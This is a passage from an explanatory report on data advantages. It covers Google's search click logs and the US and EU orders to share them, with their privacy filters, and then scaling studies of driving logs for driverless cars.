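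Judge Amit Mehta (2025) wrote in *United States v. Google LLC* that users enter nine times as many queries on Google as on all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. The lead is a little smaller on desktop computers in the United States, where Allcott and colleagues' model starts with shares of 88.9% for Google and 11.1% for Bing, or eight to one. Bing would need more than 17 years to receive as much user data as Google receives in the 13 months that Navboost covers.

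Google's data are also broader. Of 3.7 million different phrases that people searched for on the two engines in one week, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. Each phrase counts once, however many people typed it, so these figures mostly reflect rare queries, which the smaller engine may not come across in a single week. They don't show that Bing lacks data for 93% of searches, but rare queries are where a search engine is most likely to be short of data.

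However, Google trains RankEmbed on a hundredth of the data it used for earlier ranking models, and RankEmbed gives better results. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, testified that RankEmbedBERT helped particularly with long-tail queries. If the earlier models used as much data as Navboost does, a hundredth of it would be about four days of Google's traffic, or two months of Bing's. A company with a tenth of Bing's traffic could collect that much in less than two years. As with the heart-recording models described earlier, a better training method made up for having much less data.

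The other 99% of the data is still valuable. Google still uses Navboost, and it needs new logs to keep RankEmbedBERT up to date. It can also choose which 1% to train on, whereas a small competitor has to use whatever data it has. The raters' scores are a separate input that a competitor would have to pay for. Mehta concluded that the logs behind RankEmbed had contributed directly to Google's lead in quality, and included them in the data that Google must share.

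### How quality rises with query history

Several studies have measured how the results for a query change as a search engine accumulates a longer history of searches for it. They usually measure quality by the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicks on the top result. Simply comparing popular queries with rare ones would exaggerate the value of data, because many popular queries are easy. For example, a search engine doesn't need click logs to return Facebook for the query "facebook.com".

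He and co-authors (2017) avoided this problem by following new queries as they gathered their first searches, and comparing each query only with itself. Allcott and colleagues did the same with 43,991 queries for which Bing had no record in the previous year. They then had to deal with a second problem, which is that the people who type a query change over time. Early searchers for a news event want to read about it, while later ones may only want to check the date and so click less. The study therefore counted a change in click-through only if it came from a change in the top-ranked result. It fitted this formula:

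r(n) = a + β × (n^(1 − θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here n is the number of earlier searches for the query, r(n) is the click-through rate, and a is the rate at the start. The estimates are 0.0056 for β, which sets how much data help, and 0.946 for θ, which sets how quickly that benefit diminishes. If θ were 1, the rate would rise with the logarithm of n, so every doubling of n would add the same amount. With the estimated values, each doubling within the first hundred searches adds 0.4 to 0.5 of a percentage point.

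Allcott and colleagues compare their curve with the two earlier studies.

| Growth in a query's history | Rise in click-through, earlier study | Rise in click-through, Allcott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| From 300 to 1,900 searches | About 2 points (He and co-authors, 2017) | 1.5 points |
| From 1 to 5,000 searches | 3 to 5 points (Schaefer and Sapi, 2023) | 6.1 points |

The studies disagree on details, but in all of them the data help, and a large improvement takes a lot of data. Klein and co-authors (2025) kept the algorithm of a small search engine fixed and varied the amount of data it could use. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's, and the difference in overall quality came from the less popular queries.

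Allcott and colleagues estimate that if Bing had Google's data, its click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, or one more click on the top result in every 77 searches. They call this the most speculative part of their work, with good reason. The curve comes only from new queries, and they had to extend it to much longer histories than most new queries acquire. The main estimate also leaves out what a search engine learns about one query from another, though a version that includes such learning gives similar results. The estimate also assumes that Bing would keep using data as it did in 2022, although a larger log might make different ranking methods worthwhile.

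Bing supplied the study's logs, three of the five researchers used to work at Microsoft Research, and a fourth has been a litigation consultant for Google.

### Defaults, habit and brand

A small difference in quality could still decide a market if users responded strongly to it. Allcott and colleagues tested this in a field experiment with 2,354 desktop users, 96% of whom did most of their searches on Google. A browser extension recorded their searches and clicks.

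The researchers asked one group to choose a default search engine and guided them through any change. Only 1.2% of the Google users moved to Bing, so the effort of changing a setting was not what had kept them on Google. The researchers offered another group money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of the Google users offered $10 switched. When the payments ended and these users had to choose again, 33% stayed with Bing. Two-thirds of those who stayed said it was better than they had expected. Many people evidently preferred Google partly because they had never properly tried Bing.

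A third group was offered $10 to make Bing their default search engine for two days, and nobody reminded them to change it back. Of those who accepted, 46% were still using Bing two months later. Some had come to prefer it, but 42% of those who kept it said they had forgotten or been too lazy to switch back.

The experiment also tested quality directly by using the extension to reverse the order of search results on every page for some of the people it had paid to use Bing. These users rated Bing's results lower, but Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That fall was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points. Reversing the results is a far cruder change than any that a shortage of click data would cause.

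The researchers then used these responses and the curve for click data to simulate the US desktop market. The figures in the table account for how changes in market share feed back into the quality of results.

| Simulated change | Google's share | Gain or loss for users, dollars per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 0 |
| Bing gets Google's click data | 88.9% | +0.01 |
| Chrome users must choose a search engine | 87.6% | +0.07 |
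| Users know how good each engine is | 79.7% | +0.32 |
| Users know this, pay attention and can switch without effort | 75.7% | +5.92 |
| The same, and Bing gets Google's click data | 75.6% | +5.94 |
| Bing is the default on every browser | 50.0% | −72.91 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 74.2% | +0.06 |

Sharing the click data has almost no effect, partly because most Google users would never find out that Bing had improved. Sharing still makes little difference when users know the quality of both engines. Allcott and colleagues also ran the simulation with users responding to quality as strongly as their experiment allows, and the effect of sharing data remained small compared with that of users' mistaken beliefs and inertia.

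The feedback loop is therefore weak. When a change moves users from one engine to the other, the resulting shift in data adds only about 1% to the original effect. In the notation of the previous section, st is about 0.01, a hundredth of the value at which a market would tip.

Mehta gave data much more weight. The ruling calls queries and the associated data "the essential raw material for building, improving, and sustaining" a search engine. It finds that Google's contracts, which covered about half of all US queries, deprived rivals of this material and gave Google much of its lead in data. On this account, Google's data advantage comes partly from its default placements, for which it paid partners more than $26 billion in 2021.

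But Mehta also attributed Google's position to lawful causes, including the best search quality in the industry, steady innovation, skilled staff, brand recognition and Microsoft's failure to see the importance of mobile phones. Google's market share was already 80% in 2009 and grew to 89.2% by 2020. The court did not calculate how much of Google's extra data and revenue came from the exclusive contracts, and held that the law did not require it to.

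The ruling and the experiment are easier to reconcile than they look because they deal with different competitors. Allcott and colleagues estimate how more data would affect Bing, the country's second-largest search engine, which already has a long history of data on most common queries. On a logarithmic curve, each extra search helps most when an engine has very few. Weinberg of DuckDuckGo, a much smaller rival, testified that Google's user data would probably speed up DuckDuckGo's progress by years, especially on rare queries. This testimony fits the curve, but it is not neutral evidence because DuckDuckGo stood to receive the data.

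Quality may also matter more to the companies that choose defaults than to the people who use them. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, told the court that Apple has to pick what is best for its customers, and that Google is still the best. A phone maker choosing for hundreds of millions of people might notice one more useful click in 77 searches, even if few individuals would. Allcott and colleagues' model takes the defaults as given, so it leaves out this way that data could affect market share.

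On desktop computers, lacking Google's click data hurts Bing much less than default settings and users' unfamiliarity with Bing do. The lack of data is probably a serious handicap for a new search engine, at least on rare queries, but nobody has measured that as carefully. The experiment didn't cover mobile phones, where Google's lead in data is largest and switching may be harder.

### Chatbots that look things up

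People now take many of their questions to AI chatbots. A chatbot's language model can answer from what it learned in training, but this knowledge stops at a certain date and is unreliable on obscure subjects. Developers therefore connect the model to a search engine, a technique called grounding. The model turns the user's question into a search query, the engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the model reads them and writes an answer with links. In the *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explaining its final judgment, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that chatbots grounded this way do a job similar to a search engine's.

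Click logs matter at the ranking step. If the engine gives the chatbot the pest-control page instead of the forum thread, the chatbot will write a fluent answer about clearing lofts. The logs do little for the language model itself. Google considered adding click data to the pre-training of its Gemini models, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, but decided the benefit was not worth the cost. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said their companies did not use such data for pre-training either. Google does use some search data to fine-tune the model that writes AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its results page, but the plaintiffs did not establish what kind or how much.

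Gemini gets its pages from FastSearch, which uses RankEmbed's signals to produce a short list quickly. The list is lower in quality than Google's full search results, so a chatbot evidently does not need the best ranking, perhaps because it can read several pages and ignore the poor ones. Tech Policy Press' *US courts remedies not enough given Google can continue to pay for search defaults* similarly suggests that a chatbot does not need all of Google's index.

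A chatbot company needs to get search from a supplier or build its own. OpenAI asked Google for a grounding partnership, and Google declined. Dissatisfied with the quality of other suppliers, OpenAI began building its own index, which its witness, Turley, described as a multi-year project. Witnesses also described an "80-20 problem", in which a newcomer with enough capital can fairly soon build an index that answers 80% of queries, but the remaining 20% are long-tail queries that depend on obscure pages. A chatbot company that builds its own search therefore has the same difficulty with rare queries as a new search engine.

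At the time of the 2025 hearing, Google's search data had not given its chatbot, Gemini, a visible lead. Gemini was not distinctly more accurate on facts, and the plaintiffs did not show that more click data improved its answers. The *Amicus Brief* (2026) filed in the appeal by the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, argues that this has changed. It says that Google is rapidly gaining share in AI products and entrenching itself by grounding them in its own search index. But the brief also attributes the gain to Google's revenue and its payments for default placement, so the gain does not show how much the search data contributed.

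Chatbots now produce enormous logs of their own. Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, the Gemini app 140 million, and Perplexity, a start-up that combines search with other companies' models, 30 million. Google's search engine receives billions a day. OpenAI's log is thus within reach of Google's in size, which has been true of few companies outside search.

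Chatbot logs contain different information from search logs. Many prompts ask for an email or a piece of code, and provide no evidence about which web pages are good. When a prompt does lead to a search, the chatbot chooses which pages to read, and the user sees only the finished answer. If the user then rephrases the question or gives up, the log doesn't show which page was at fault. A click on a cited link is more like an ordinary search record, but users who are happy with the answer have little reason to click. Unlike in a search log, users may correct the chatbot in words, such as "no, the wasps are inside the box and the birds have already laid". Chatbot logs are therefore probably better than search logs for learning what people want, but worse, query for query, for learning how to rank pages.

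Some evidence in the case suggests that AI Overviews have reduced clicks on Google's ordinary results, and people ask longer questions in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like version of search. Longer queries are less likely to repeat word for word, so a table of past clicks like Navboost will cover fewer of them. Ranking should then depend more on models like RankEmbed, which need much less data and can handle wording that was not in their training data. A rival can train such a model without 17 years of clicks.

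## Orders to share Google's search data in the United States and Europe

A rival still needs some click data to train such a model, and authorities in the United States and Europe have ordered Google to supply it. In the United States, Judge Mehta ordered this as a remedy after finding that Google had broken antitrust law. In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act requires the largest search engine to share data even if it has done nothing wrong. By the start of December 2026, no competitor appears to have received any data under either order.

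### What Google must share in the United States

The government had asked Judge Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, show users a choice of search engines and stop paying for default placement. He refused all three requests in September 2025, but he forbade exclusive contracts. He also ordered Google to give competitors data about its index and users, and to supply them with search results and ads. The final judgment of December 2025 turned this into detailed rules that last six years.

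Index data describe the web pages that Google has collected. They include each page's address, when Google first found and last crawled it, and a spam score. A competitor must still fetch the pages itself, but it learns which ones exist and how often to revisit them. Mehta wrote that the size of Google's index gives it a key advantage over small search engines like DuckDuckGo and newer products like ChatGPT (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

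User-side data are the query and click logs behind Google's Glue and RankEmbed systems. Google does not have to share its algorithms. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) notes that Google also need not hand over data that are largely a product of its engineering, and that competitors will pay for the data they receive.

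Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia excluded ads data, the records of which advertisements people saw and clicked. The plaintiffs (the federal government and a group of states) had not shown how sharing these records would increase competition in search advertising, and he held that he could not order a remedy without evidence for it. A competitor can instead get ads through syndication, in which Google answers the competitor's queries with results or ads for the competitor to display. Mehta intended syndicated results for temporary use by companies that need time to build their own search engines. Google must offer these results on financial terms no worse than those it gives any other syndication customer.

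Only a "qualified competitor" may receive any of this. It must meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest and compete in or with the markets for search and search advertising. The plaintiffs decide who qualifies, in consultation with a technical committee. Google persuaded Mehta that companies should have to requalify every year, because a company might otherwise drop its plans once it had the data, or put its own label on Google's results. The plaintiffs called this red tape, but Mehta replied that Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI would face none.

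Mehta named OpenAI because AI companies can qualify to receive Google's search data. The plaintiffs wanted the judgment to cover every product that uses generative AI, which would have included features of Google Photos and Gmail. He limited it to products whose principal functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics from public information.

A qualified competitor may use the data to answer queries and improve its algorithms, as long as it does so to serve users through a search engine, search ads or an AI product of this type. It may not sell or share the data unless the committee or the court agrees. But it may sell its own search results, even if Google's data helped produce them, so an AI developer too small to qualify could still benefit by buying results from a company that qualifies.

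### The arguments on appeal

Both sides have appealed. Google's main objection to the data order, in its *Appellant-Cross-Appellee's Initial Principal Brief* (2026), is that Mehta never determined how much market share it would have lost without the exclusive contracts. Google adds that it had most of its market share before the conduct at issue began. An Apple executive testified that Microsoft could not have won the default on Apple's devices at any price. The plaintiffs' expert estimated the lost share, but Mehta rejected the estimate as too speculative.

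Mehta relied instead on his confidence that the contracts had contributed significantly to the monopoly. Google argues that a judge who is 80% confident that illegal conduct won a company 5% of a market should order a different remedy from one who is 80% confident that it won 45%, but that Mehta's method would treat the two cases alike. Google concludes that the order confiscates an advantage it earned lawfully and gives competitors "resources superior to anything they could have developed on their own". Like Abbott's warning about compulsory sharing, this is an objection to free-riding. It also applies to the recipients, who would have less reason to invest in their own data.

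The government replies that Mehta found the contracts widened Google's lead in data enough to keep competitors from threatening it, although he did not quantify the effect. It argues that when the size of the effect is uncertain, the company that broke the law should bear the risk. A ban on new exclusive contracts would let Google keep whatever it gained from the old ones. The government also asks why Google paid so much for default placements if nobody else could have won them.

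Some of the government's evidence comes from Windows computers, where Bing is the default in Microsoft's Edge browser. Mehta found that the added searches had helped Microsoft bring Bing's quality there nearly level with Google's. This supports the claim that data improve results, though the same searches also brought in advertising revenue that Microsoft could spend on Bing. The government also quotes Google's chief scientist, who said, "We don't have better algorithms than anyone else. We just have more data." His claim is harder to defend now that RankEmbed does better with far less data.

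Google's example is logically sound, and the estimate that its click data would barely change Bing's market share suggests that sharing the data may have little effect. But Google would then lose few users, which weakens the complaint about confiscation. Neither point shows how sharing would affect newer and smaller search engines, which have more to gain from the data than Bing has.

Google objects separately to helping AI companies, arguing that their products did not exist at the time of the conduct at issue, that Mehta found the market for them highly competitive, and that OpenAI reported a share of about 85%. Mehta had already answered that a chatbot connected to a search engine does a similar job to the engine, and that Google should not be able to carry its dominance from one product to the other. He relied on the antitrust case against Microsoft, in which a court in 2002 extended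 the remedy to new technologies that could work like the ones Microsoft had suppressed. Google says the comparison fails because the products in that case could have helped rival operating systems compete with Windows, whereas nobody has shown that helping chatbots would help rival search engines compete with Google.

Disclosure is also hard to undo. The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026) reports Google's argument that it could not recover its trade secrets if it handed them over and then won the appeal. According to MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*, Google also warned of harm to advertisers and to users' privacy. Mehta wrote that the user data would probably contain highly sensitive information about individuals even after safeguards. The technical committee still has to work out those safeguards, so it is not yet clear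 how useful the American data will be.

The government's own appeal argues that Mehta should have decided whether competition can recover while Google still pays to be the default search engine. Defaults and habit strongly influenced users in the Bing experiment, so a ruling on these payments could affect Google's market share more than the order to share data.

### Which American duties are in force

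MLex's *Google seeks partial stay of judgment in US DOJ's search monopoly lawsuit* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Google asked Mehta to suspend, until the appeal was over, the requirements to share index and user data and to syndicate results and ads. Google did not ask him to suspend the other requirements, such as the one-year limit on contracts to preload its apps.

Mehta refused to stay the judgment on 7 May. According to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026), he reasoned that data sharing was still months away and that nobody yet had a concrete idea of the harm it might do. The Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask for a stay again. All of Google's duties remain in force, but those on data and syndication have no practical effect until competitors qualify and the plaintiffs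 and the committee settle the terms.

Progress has been slow. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026) shows that in August the parties were still negotiating whether anyone could compel the committee's staff to testify. They also disagreed over whether Google may see competitors' applications. Courthouse News' *DOJ takes aim at Google's access to rival data* reports that a DuckDuckGo executive warned that Google could read its rivals' business plans. In late October, Google told the court that the enforcers' proposals went beyond the judgment, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

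The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit had not heard the case by the start of December 2026. Both sides had asked the court to prioritize it and hear argument as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

### Google's first European dataset

In Europe, Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act has required Google since 7 March 2024 to give other search engines its data on rankings, queries, clicks and views, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Google must first anonymise any personal data of the people who searched. It opened a licensing programme the day before the duty took effect. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries from EU rivals' data* (Rijo, 2026) describes the programme based on the European Commission's account. Rijo runs PPC Land, a news site on online advertising.

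The dataset contained about 30 billion rows per quarter. Each row gave a query, a country, a type of device and a result, along with the result's average rank and the number of times people saw and clicked it. The dataset didn't record what users did after clicking. Google released each quarter's data three months after the quarter ended, so a search was on average four and a half months old when a competitor received it.

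Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months, so the text alone did not identify any one of them. It released the figures for a result only if at least five signed-in users in the same country, on the same type of device, had seen it.

The Commission found that this protection removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries. A counterproposal co-written by a privacy engineer at DuckDuckGo estimated that the dataset left out more than 99% of distinct queries and about 42% of all searches.

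A rough calculation shows why those remaining queries were of little use. Google has about 90% of European searches, or nine times as many as all its competitors combined. If people search for the same things on every engine, a query that 30 people typed on Google would have been typed about 30/9 = 3.3 times on the other engines combined. The chance that none of them had received it is about e^(−3.3), or 4%. A single small engine might well not have received it, but the programme mostly supplied data on queries that at least one of Google's competitors had already received.

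According to the Commission, there was no meaningful uptake. The privacy engineer Damien Desfontaines, whom the Commission asked for help in October 2025, concluded that Google's choices had made the data "all but useless for optimizing a search engine" (Rijo, 2026, *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*).

### The decision of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted a decision (case DMA.100209) that specifies how Google must comply. The decision is binding and Google can challenge it in court, but it contains no fine and no finding that Google broke the law (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). Google must start sharing search data in January 2027. The table compares the new terms, set out by Rijo and in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, with those of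 the earlier programme.

| | Google's programme of 2024 | Decision of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Search engines, but not chatbots | Search engines and chatbots that offer search |
| Form of the data | Quarterly totals | Daily records |
| Age on delivery | 4.5 months on average | At least 7 days, and otherwise as fresh as Google's own data where feasible |
| Finest location | Country | Small statistical region (NUTS 3) |
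| User behaviour | Clicks | Clicks, other actions and approximate time spent |
| Maximum access | 3 years | 5 years for each recipient |
| Basis of the price | Value of the data | Cost of sharing them, plus a limited return |

An applicant must have run a search service in the EU for two years or, if it is younger than that, have raised more than €50 million. It also needs at least 50,000 monthly EU users. An independent auditor must approve its safeguards before it receives any data, again within six months, and then every year. These conditions exclude most university groups and any open-weight developer that publishes models but runs no search service. The decision also excludes companies controlled by a country that poses serious cybersecurity or data protection risks, which may rule out some foreign developers.

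The Commission lets recipients use the data only to improve search. A chatbot company may use the data to choose better pages for its model to read, but may not train a general-purpose AI model on the data. The American licence does not explicitly ban such training, and Mehta's reading of it would probably allow a qualified AI company to train on the data if this improved how its product answers questions. The Commission also forbids recipients to use the data for advertising or consumer profiling, or to copy Google's results systematically. The ban on copying, the seven-day delay and the five-year limit are meant to make recipients develop their own technology, which partly answers the objection about free-riding.

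The price covers the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return on the capital required. Google can add a margin only in exceptional cases, for example when the buyer is a very large search engine. Each recipient's share of the set-up costs is the total divided by the number of recipients at the start. If set-up costs €10 million and five companies sign up at the start, each owes €2 million; if 20 sign up, each owes €500,000. Later recipients pay the same share, so a slow start would make the data more expensive for everyone.

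### A common query and a rare one

The first step in the new method of anonymisation is to cut the links between one person's searches. Google removes account names, internet addresses and exact times, leaving what the Commission calls a haystack of loose queries. Linked searches can identify a person even when the name is removed. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names but each user's searches still grouped together, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from hers.

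Next, Google drops searches that are unusually long or contain a word that fewer than 50 people have used. This removes most full names, passwords and account numbers. Finally, every remaining record must match at least 1,000 signed-in users in region, type of device and language. If too few match, Google makes the details vaguer or drops the record. This is a form of k-anonymity, a privacy standard under which each person shares the relevant attributes with at least k − 1 others. Here k is 1,000, and the Commission expects 95% of users to be in groups of at least 29,000.

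Desfontaines illustrates the value of search logs with one of his own sessions. He typed "grand prix", looked at the results for less than two seconds and clicked nothing. He then typed "grand prix attack", spent 1.5 seconds on a chess.com page and 37.8 seconds on a Reddit thread, and left to watch a chess video.

"Grand prix" is a common query, so it easily passed the old 30-user filter. A competitor would have learned how often people in each country clicked each result, but only months later, long after the race they were asking about. The query also passes under the new rules because both words are common, and the competitor gets individual records after about a week. One record might show Desfontaines's search with no click. Another might show "grand prix attack", with a very short visit to chess.com and a longer one to Reddit. Google can still see in its own logs that the same person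 made both searches, but the competitor cannot. That link is the best evidence that some people who type just "grand prix" are looking for a chess opening.

Suppose that 12 signed-in users in Ireland typed the rare query "wasps in blue tit box april" over 13 months. The old filter required 30 users, so a competitor would have received nothing about the query. The new filter checks each word separately, and far more than 50 people have used each one. The query is also short, and well over 1,000 users search in English from phones in the south-west of Ireland. The record therefore passes, and the competitor can learn that people leave the pest-control page quickly and stay on the birdwatchers' forum. If one of the 12 had searched on a tablet set to Estonian, Google might have had to widen the region or drop that record.

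These 12 records would help a competitor much more than 12 more records of "grand prix". On the curve that Allcott and colleagues fitted to Bing's logs, going from 1 earlier search to 12 raises the click-through rate by about 1.5 percentage points. Adding 12 searches to 100,000 earlier ones raises the rate by about 0.0001 percentage points. The curve comes from complete logs, so altered records would probably help somewhat less in both cases.

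Suppose someone types an old boiler's part number, which only 20 people have ever searched for. The query fails both the old filter and the new one, so the competitor never learns which page has the right manual. A part number identifies nobody, but a test based on how many people use a word cannot distinguish it from an unusual surname.

The new filters still keep far more than the old ones did. *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* reports that losses fell from more than 99%, apparently of distinct queries, to under 5% (Rijo, 2026). Most distinct queries are evidently rare combinations of common words, like the one about wasps.

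### Disputes over privacy and checking

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, commented on a draft of the decision in May, and its chair, Talus (2026), sent the Commission a list of suggestions. The board's main point was that changes to the data themselves must provide most of the protection for people, and that contracts may address only the risk that remains. A contract does not bind someone who steals the data from the company that receives them. The board said that the remaining risk of identification had to be insignificant in practice. It did not endorse the method as a whole, and warned that the same measures might not be enough in other cases.

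The board was also concerned that chatbots would widen the uses of the data and the ways someone might identify a person from it. It had at first understood that recipients could train any AI model on the data. The final ban on training general-purpose models removes one way a private search could become public, since a language model can memorise unusual text and repeat it to strangers. The Commission's account of the decision also treats changes to the data as essential, much as the board had asked.

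The anonymisation protects only the person who types a query. If somebody searches for the footballer Kylian Mbappé, Mbappé's name can stay in the data. Recipients must comply with general data protection law when they handle data about people named in queries.

Google says that the decision risks undermining privacy and security for millions of Europeans. Desfontaines replies that a company with Google's expertise could have produced a far more useful dataset had it wanted to. Both have a stake in the dispute, since Google would prefer to keep the data and Desfontaines worked on the new method. The Commission and Google tested the method over several rounds. The Commission can reopen the decision if new tests show that people are identifiable, but other companies will already have copies of the data by then.

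DuckDuckGo has the opposite worry. Aurélien Mähl, who leads its public policy work, welcomed the new method in an interview in October 2026 but complained that nobody outside Google will audit the filters it applies or the costs it reports. The companies that receive the data, by contrast, must pass strict audits. DuckDuckGo has an interest in getting the data for less, but its complaint is reasonable. Google will run the software that detects personal data, and whenever the software wrongly flags a harmless word as a name, a competitor loses a useful record. Higher reported costs would also raise the price. The Commission will have some oversight, because Google must submit technical information on its detectors and estimates of its costs, but it is less certain that the Commission can spot an overcautious filter without an auditor of its own.

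### What sharing can and cannot transfer

Unlike the old filter, which withheld every rare query, the new one releases rare queries made up entirely of common words, and so recovers most of the useful data. Some risk remains, because a query such as "Baker affair with brother-in-law" contains no rare word but in a small town might be enough to identify the person who typed it. For such queries, protection depends on the data not linking them to the person's other searches, on the location being vague, and on the recipient's contract.

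A competitor will not get rare words, which include secrets but also the names of obscure people, places and products. It also will not see how a user rephrased a failed search, or any data from the past seven days, when interest in a news event may be highest. About 15% of the queries Google receives each day are new, so no log of past searches contains them.

A model like RankEmbed can make up for part of this, since loose records of queries and clicks are enough to train it. But it cannot identify what an unfamiliar part number refers to, so Google keeps its advantage on such queries unless the competitor finds the answer in the text of a web page.

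Sharing search data also doesn't change default search engines or users' habits. When sharing ends after five years, a European recipient will presumably still have the ranking models it trained, but its supply of new queries will again depend on how many people use its search engine.

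## Driverless cars: Tesla's, Waymo's and open driving data

Unlike a search log, which records what people clicked, a driving log contains sensor data on how somebody drove a car through traffic and how the traffic reacted. A company can get this data only by putting cars on the road or from somebody who has.

### What a driving log contains

A car that collects training data films the road with several cameras and often measures distances with lidar and radar. Its computer also records the steering, braking, speed and position, and timestamps every reading using one clock. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used a fairly simple dataset of this kind from the chip company Nvidia. It contained images taken ten times a second by three cameras, the car's speed and acceleration, and its path over the next three seconds. Labels worked out from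 a map showed whether the driver was about to turn or change lanes.

Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres a second comes up behind a cyclist. The cyclist glances over one shoulder, the driver eases off the accelerator, and two seconds later the cyclist swerves around a pothole. The car's log contains what the driver could see, what the driver did and what happened next, on the same timeline.

A dashcam video of the same scene on the web would show the cyclist and the pothole, but not the pedals, the exact distances or the route the driver meant to take. A developer can estimate the car's motion from how the scenery moves, but at this speed a timing error of 0.2 seconds puts the estimated position off by three metres. People also tend to upload crashes rather than the uneventful hours around them, so web clips misrepresent how often a cyclist who looks round swerves.

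Web data still helps driverless cars recognise things. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini to interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. But Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that such models are too slow to control a car and are poor at spatial reasoning. They give hints to a faster system trained on driving logs.

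### Waymo's scaling study

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much Waymo's logs improve a model. They trained 84 models of different sizes to predict movement in traffic. Each model received five seconds of history, including the positions and speeds of road users, the layout of the road and the state of the traffic lights. It then predicted the next 11 seconds for eight road users, one of which could be Waymo's own car.

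The data covered 5.6 million miles and about 500,000 hours according to the paper's summary, or 447,000 hours according to its table. Waymo's safety drivers drove all of these miles by hand. The study therefore measures the value of recorded human driving and does not directly measure the value of the driverless miles for which Waymo is better known.

The error formula extends the learning curve by one term:

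L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model, and the new term, A / N^α, is the error that remains because the model is too small to learn everything in the data. When Baniodeh and colleagues increased model size, data and computing power together, the error fell along a power law towards a floor. The floor may be due to real unpredictability in traffic, but they suspect that it comes at least partly from the limited dataset, overlapping examples and how little information the models received about each scene.

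For a computing budget C, the best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best amount of data as C^0.44. With ten times the computing power, a developer should therefore make the model 4.3 times as large and use 2.8 times as much data. The paper's statement that the model should grow 1.5 times as fast as the data refers to the ratio of the exponents, which is 1.43, with margins of error that allow anything from about 1.1 to 1.9.

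A developer's need for data grows more slowly than its computing power, but it is large to begin with. For the same computing power, the best driving model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model and needed far more training data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a great deal of it to learn the less common manoeuvres.

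They also tested whether a model could learn to drive by watching other people. They removed Waymo's car from the training examples, then had the models predict that car's movements. Ten miles of this data were as useful as two to three miles that included the car. An outsider could benefit from this, since nobody can stop its test cars from recording the traffic around them. But the data came from sensors on Waymo's cars, in places where Waymo drives, and data from a camera on a bridge or a different make of car might be less useful.

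### Predicting a path and driving it

These results come mostly from open-loop tests, in which a model predicts what a driver did next and the researchers compare the prediction with the recording. The model's mistakes don't change the input it receives next, as they would in a closed-loop test, where the model drives a simulated car.

Naumann and colleagues ran both kinds of test on end-to-end models, which turn camera images directly into a planned path. They trained the models on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. The open-loop test measured the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions after three seconds. This error kept falling as the data grew, but slowly. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced it from 93.6 to 91.2 centimetres. The researchers then estimated how much more driving further gains would require.

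| Further reduction in error | Extra driving needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 hours |
| 3% | 29,000 hours |
| 5% | 273,000 hours |

These estimates are probably too low, because the same method predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192 hours.

The fitted curve has a fairly steep exponent, about 0.4, but also a high floor. By that fit, more data could remove only about 7% of the error left at 8,192 hours. Part of the floor was due to the model's size, the A / N^α term in the formula, which no amount of data can reduce. A larger model, with 31.5 million parameters instead of 18.4 million, reached the same error with about 3,000 hours of data. A developer whose own curve flattens may wrongly conclude that it has enough data.

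The closed-loop results were much worse. In two motorway scenarios with little traffic, increasing the training data to 256 hours let the models drive further before leaving the road. After that, they stayed at about one kilometre between failures even with 32 times as much data, and larger models did not help.

One likely reason is that good drivers rarely have to correct a mistake, so more recordings of them add few examples of recovery. If the model drifts 20 centimetres towards the edge of the lane, the logs have few examples of a car in that position, so the next prediction is a little worse and the car drifts further. Naumann and colleagues suggest adding artificial recoveries to the data, or training the model in closed loop so that it learns from its own mistakes.

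Baniodeh and colleagues had a more encouraging result, with their models failing in fewer simulated scenarios as training compute increased. They counted a collision as a failure, but also progress much faster or slower than the human driver's, so the test partly measured imitation and would penalise a car that was safely slower. Their models also received ready-made descriptions of each scene, while Nvidia's had to interpret simulated images that differ from real ones. Either difference could explain why their models kept improving and Nvidia's stopped. Together the studies suggest that a large collection of driving logs is worth less than the open-loop curve implies, unless the developer can also train the model to recover from mistakes.

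### Supervised and driverless miles

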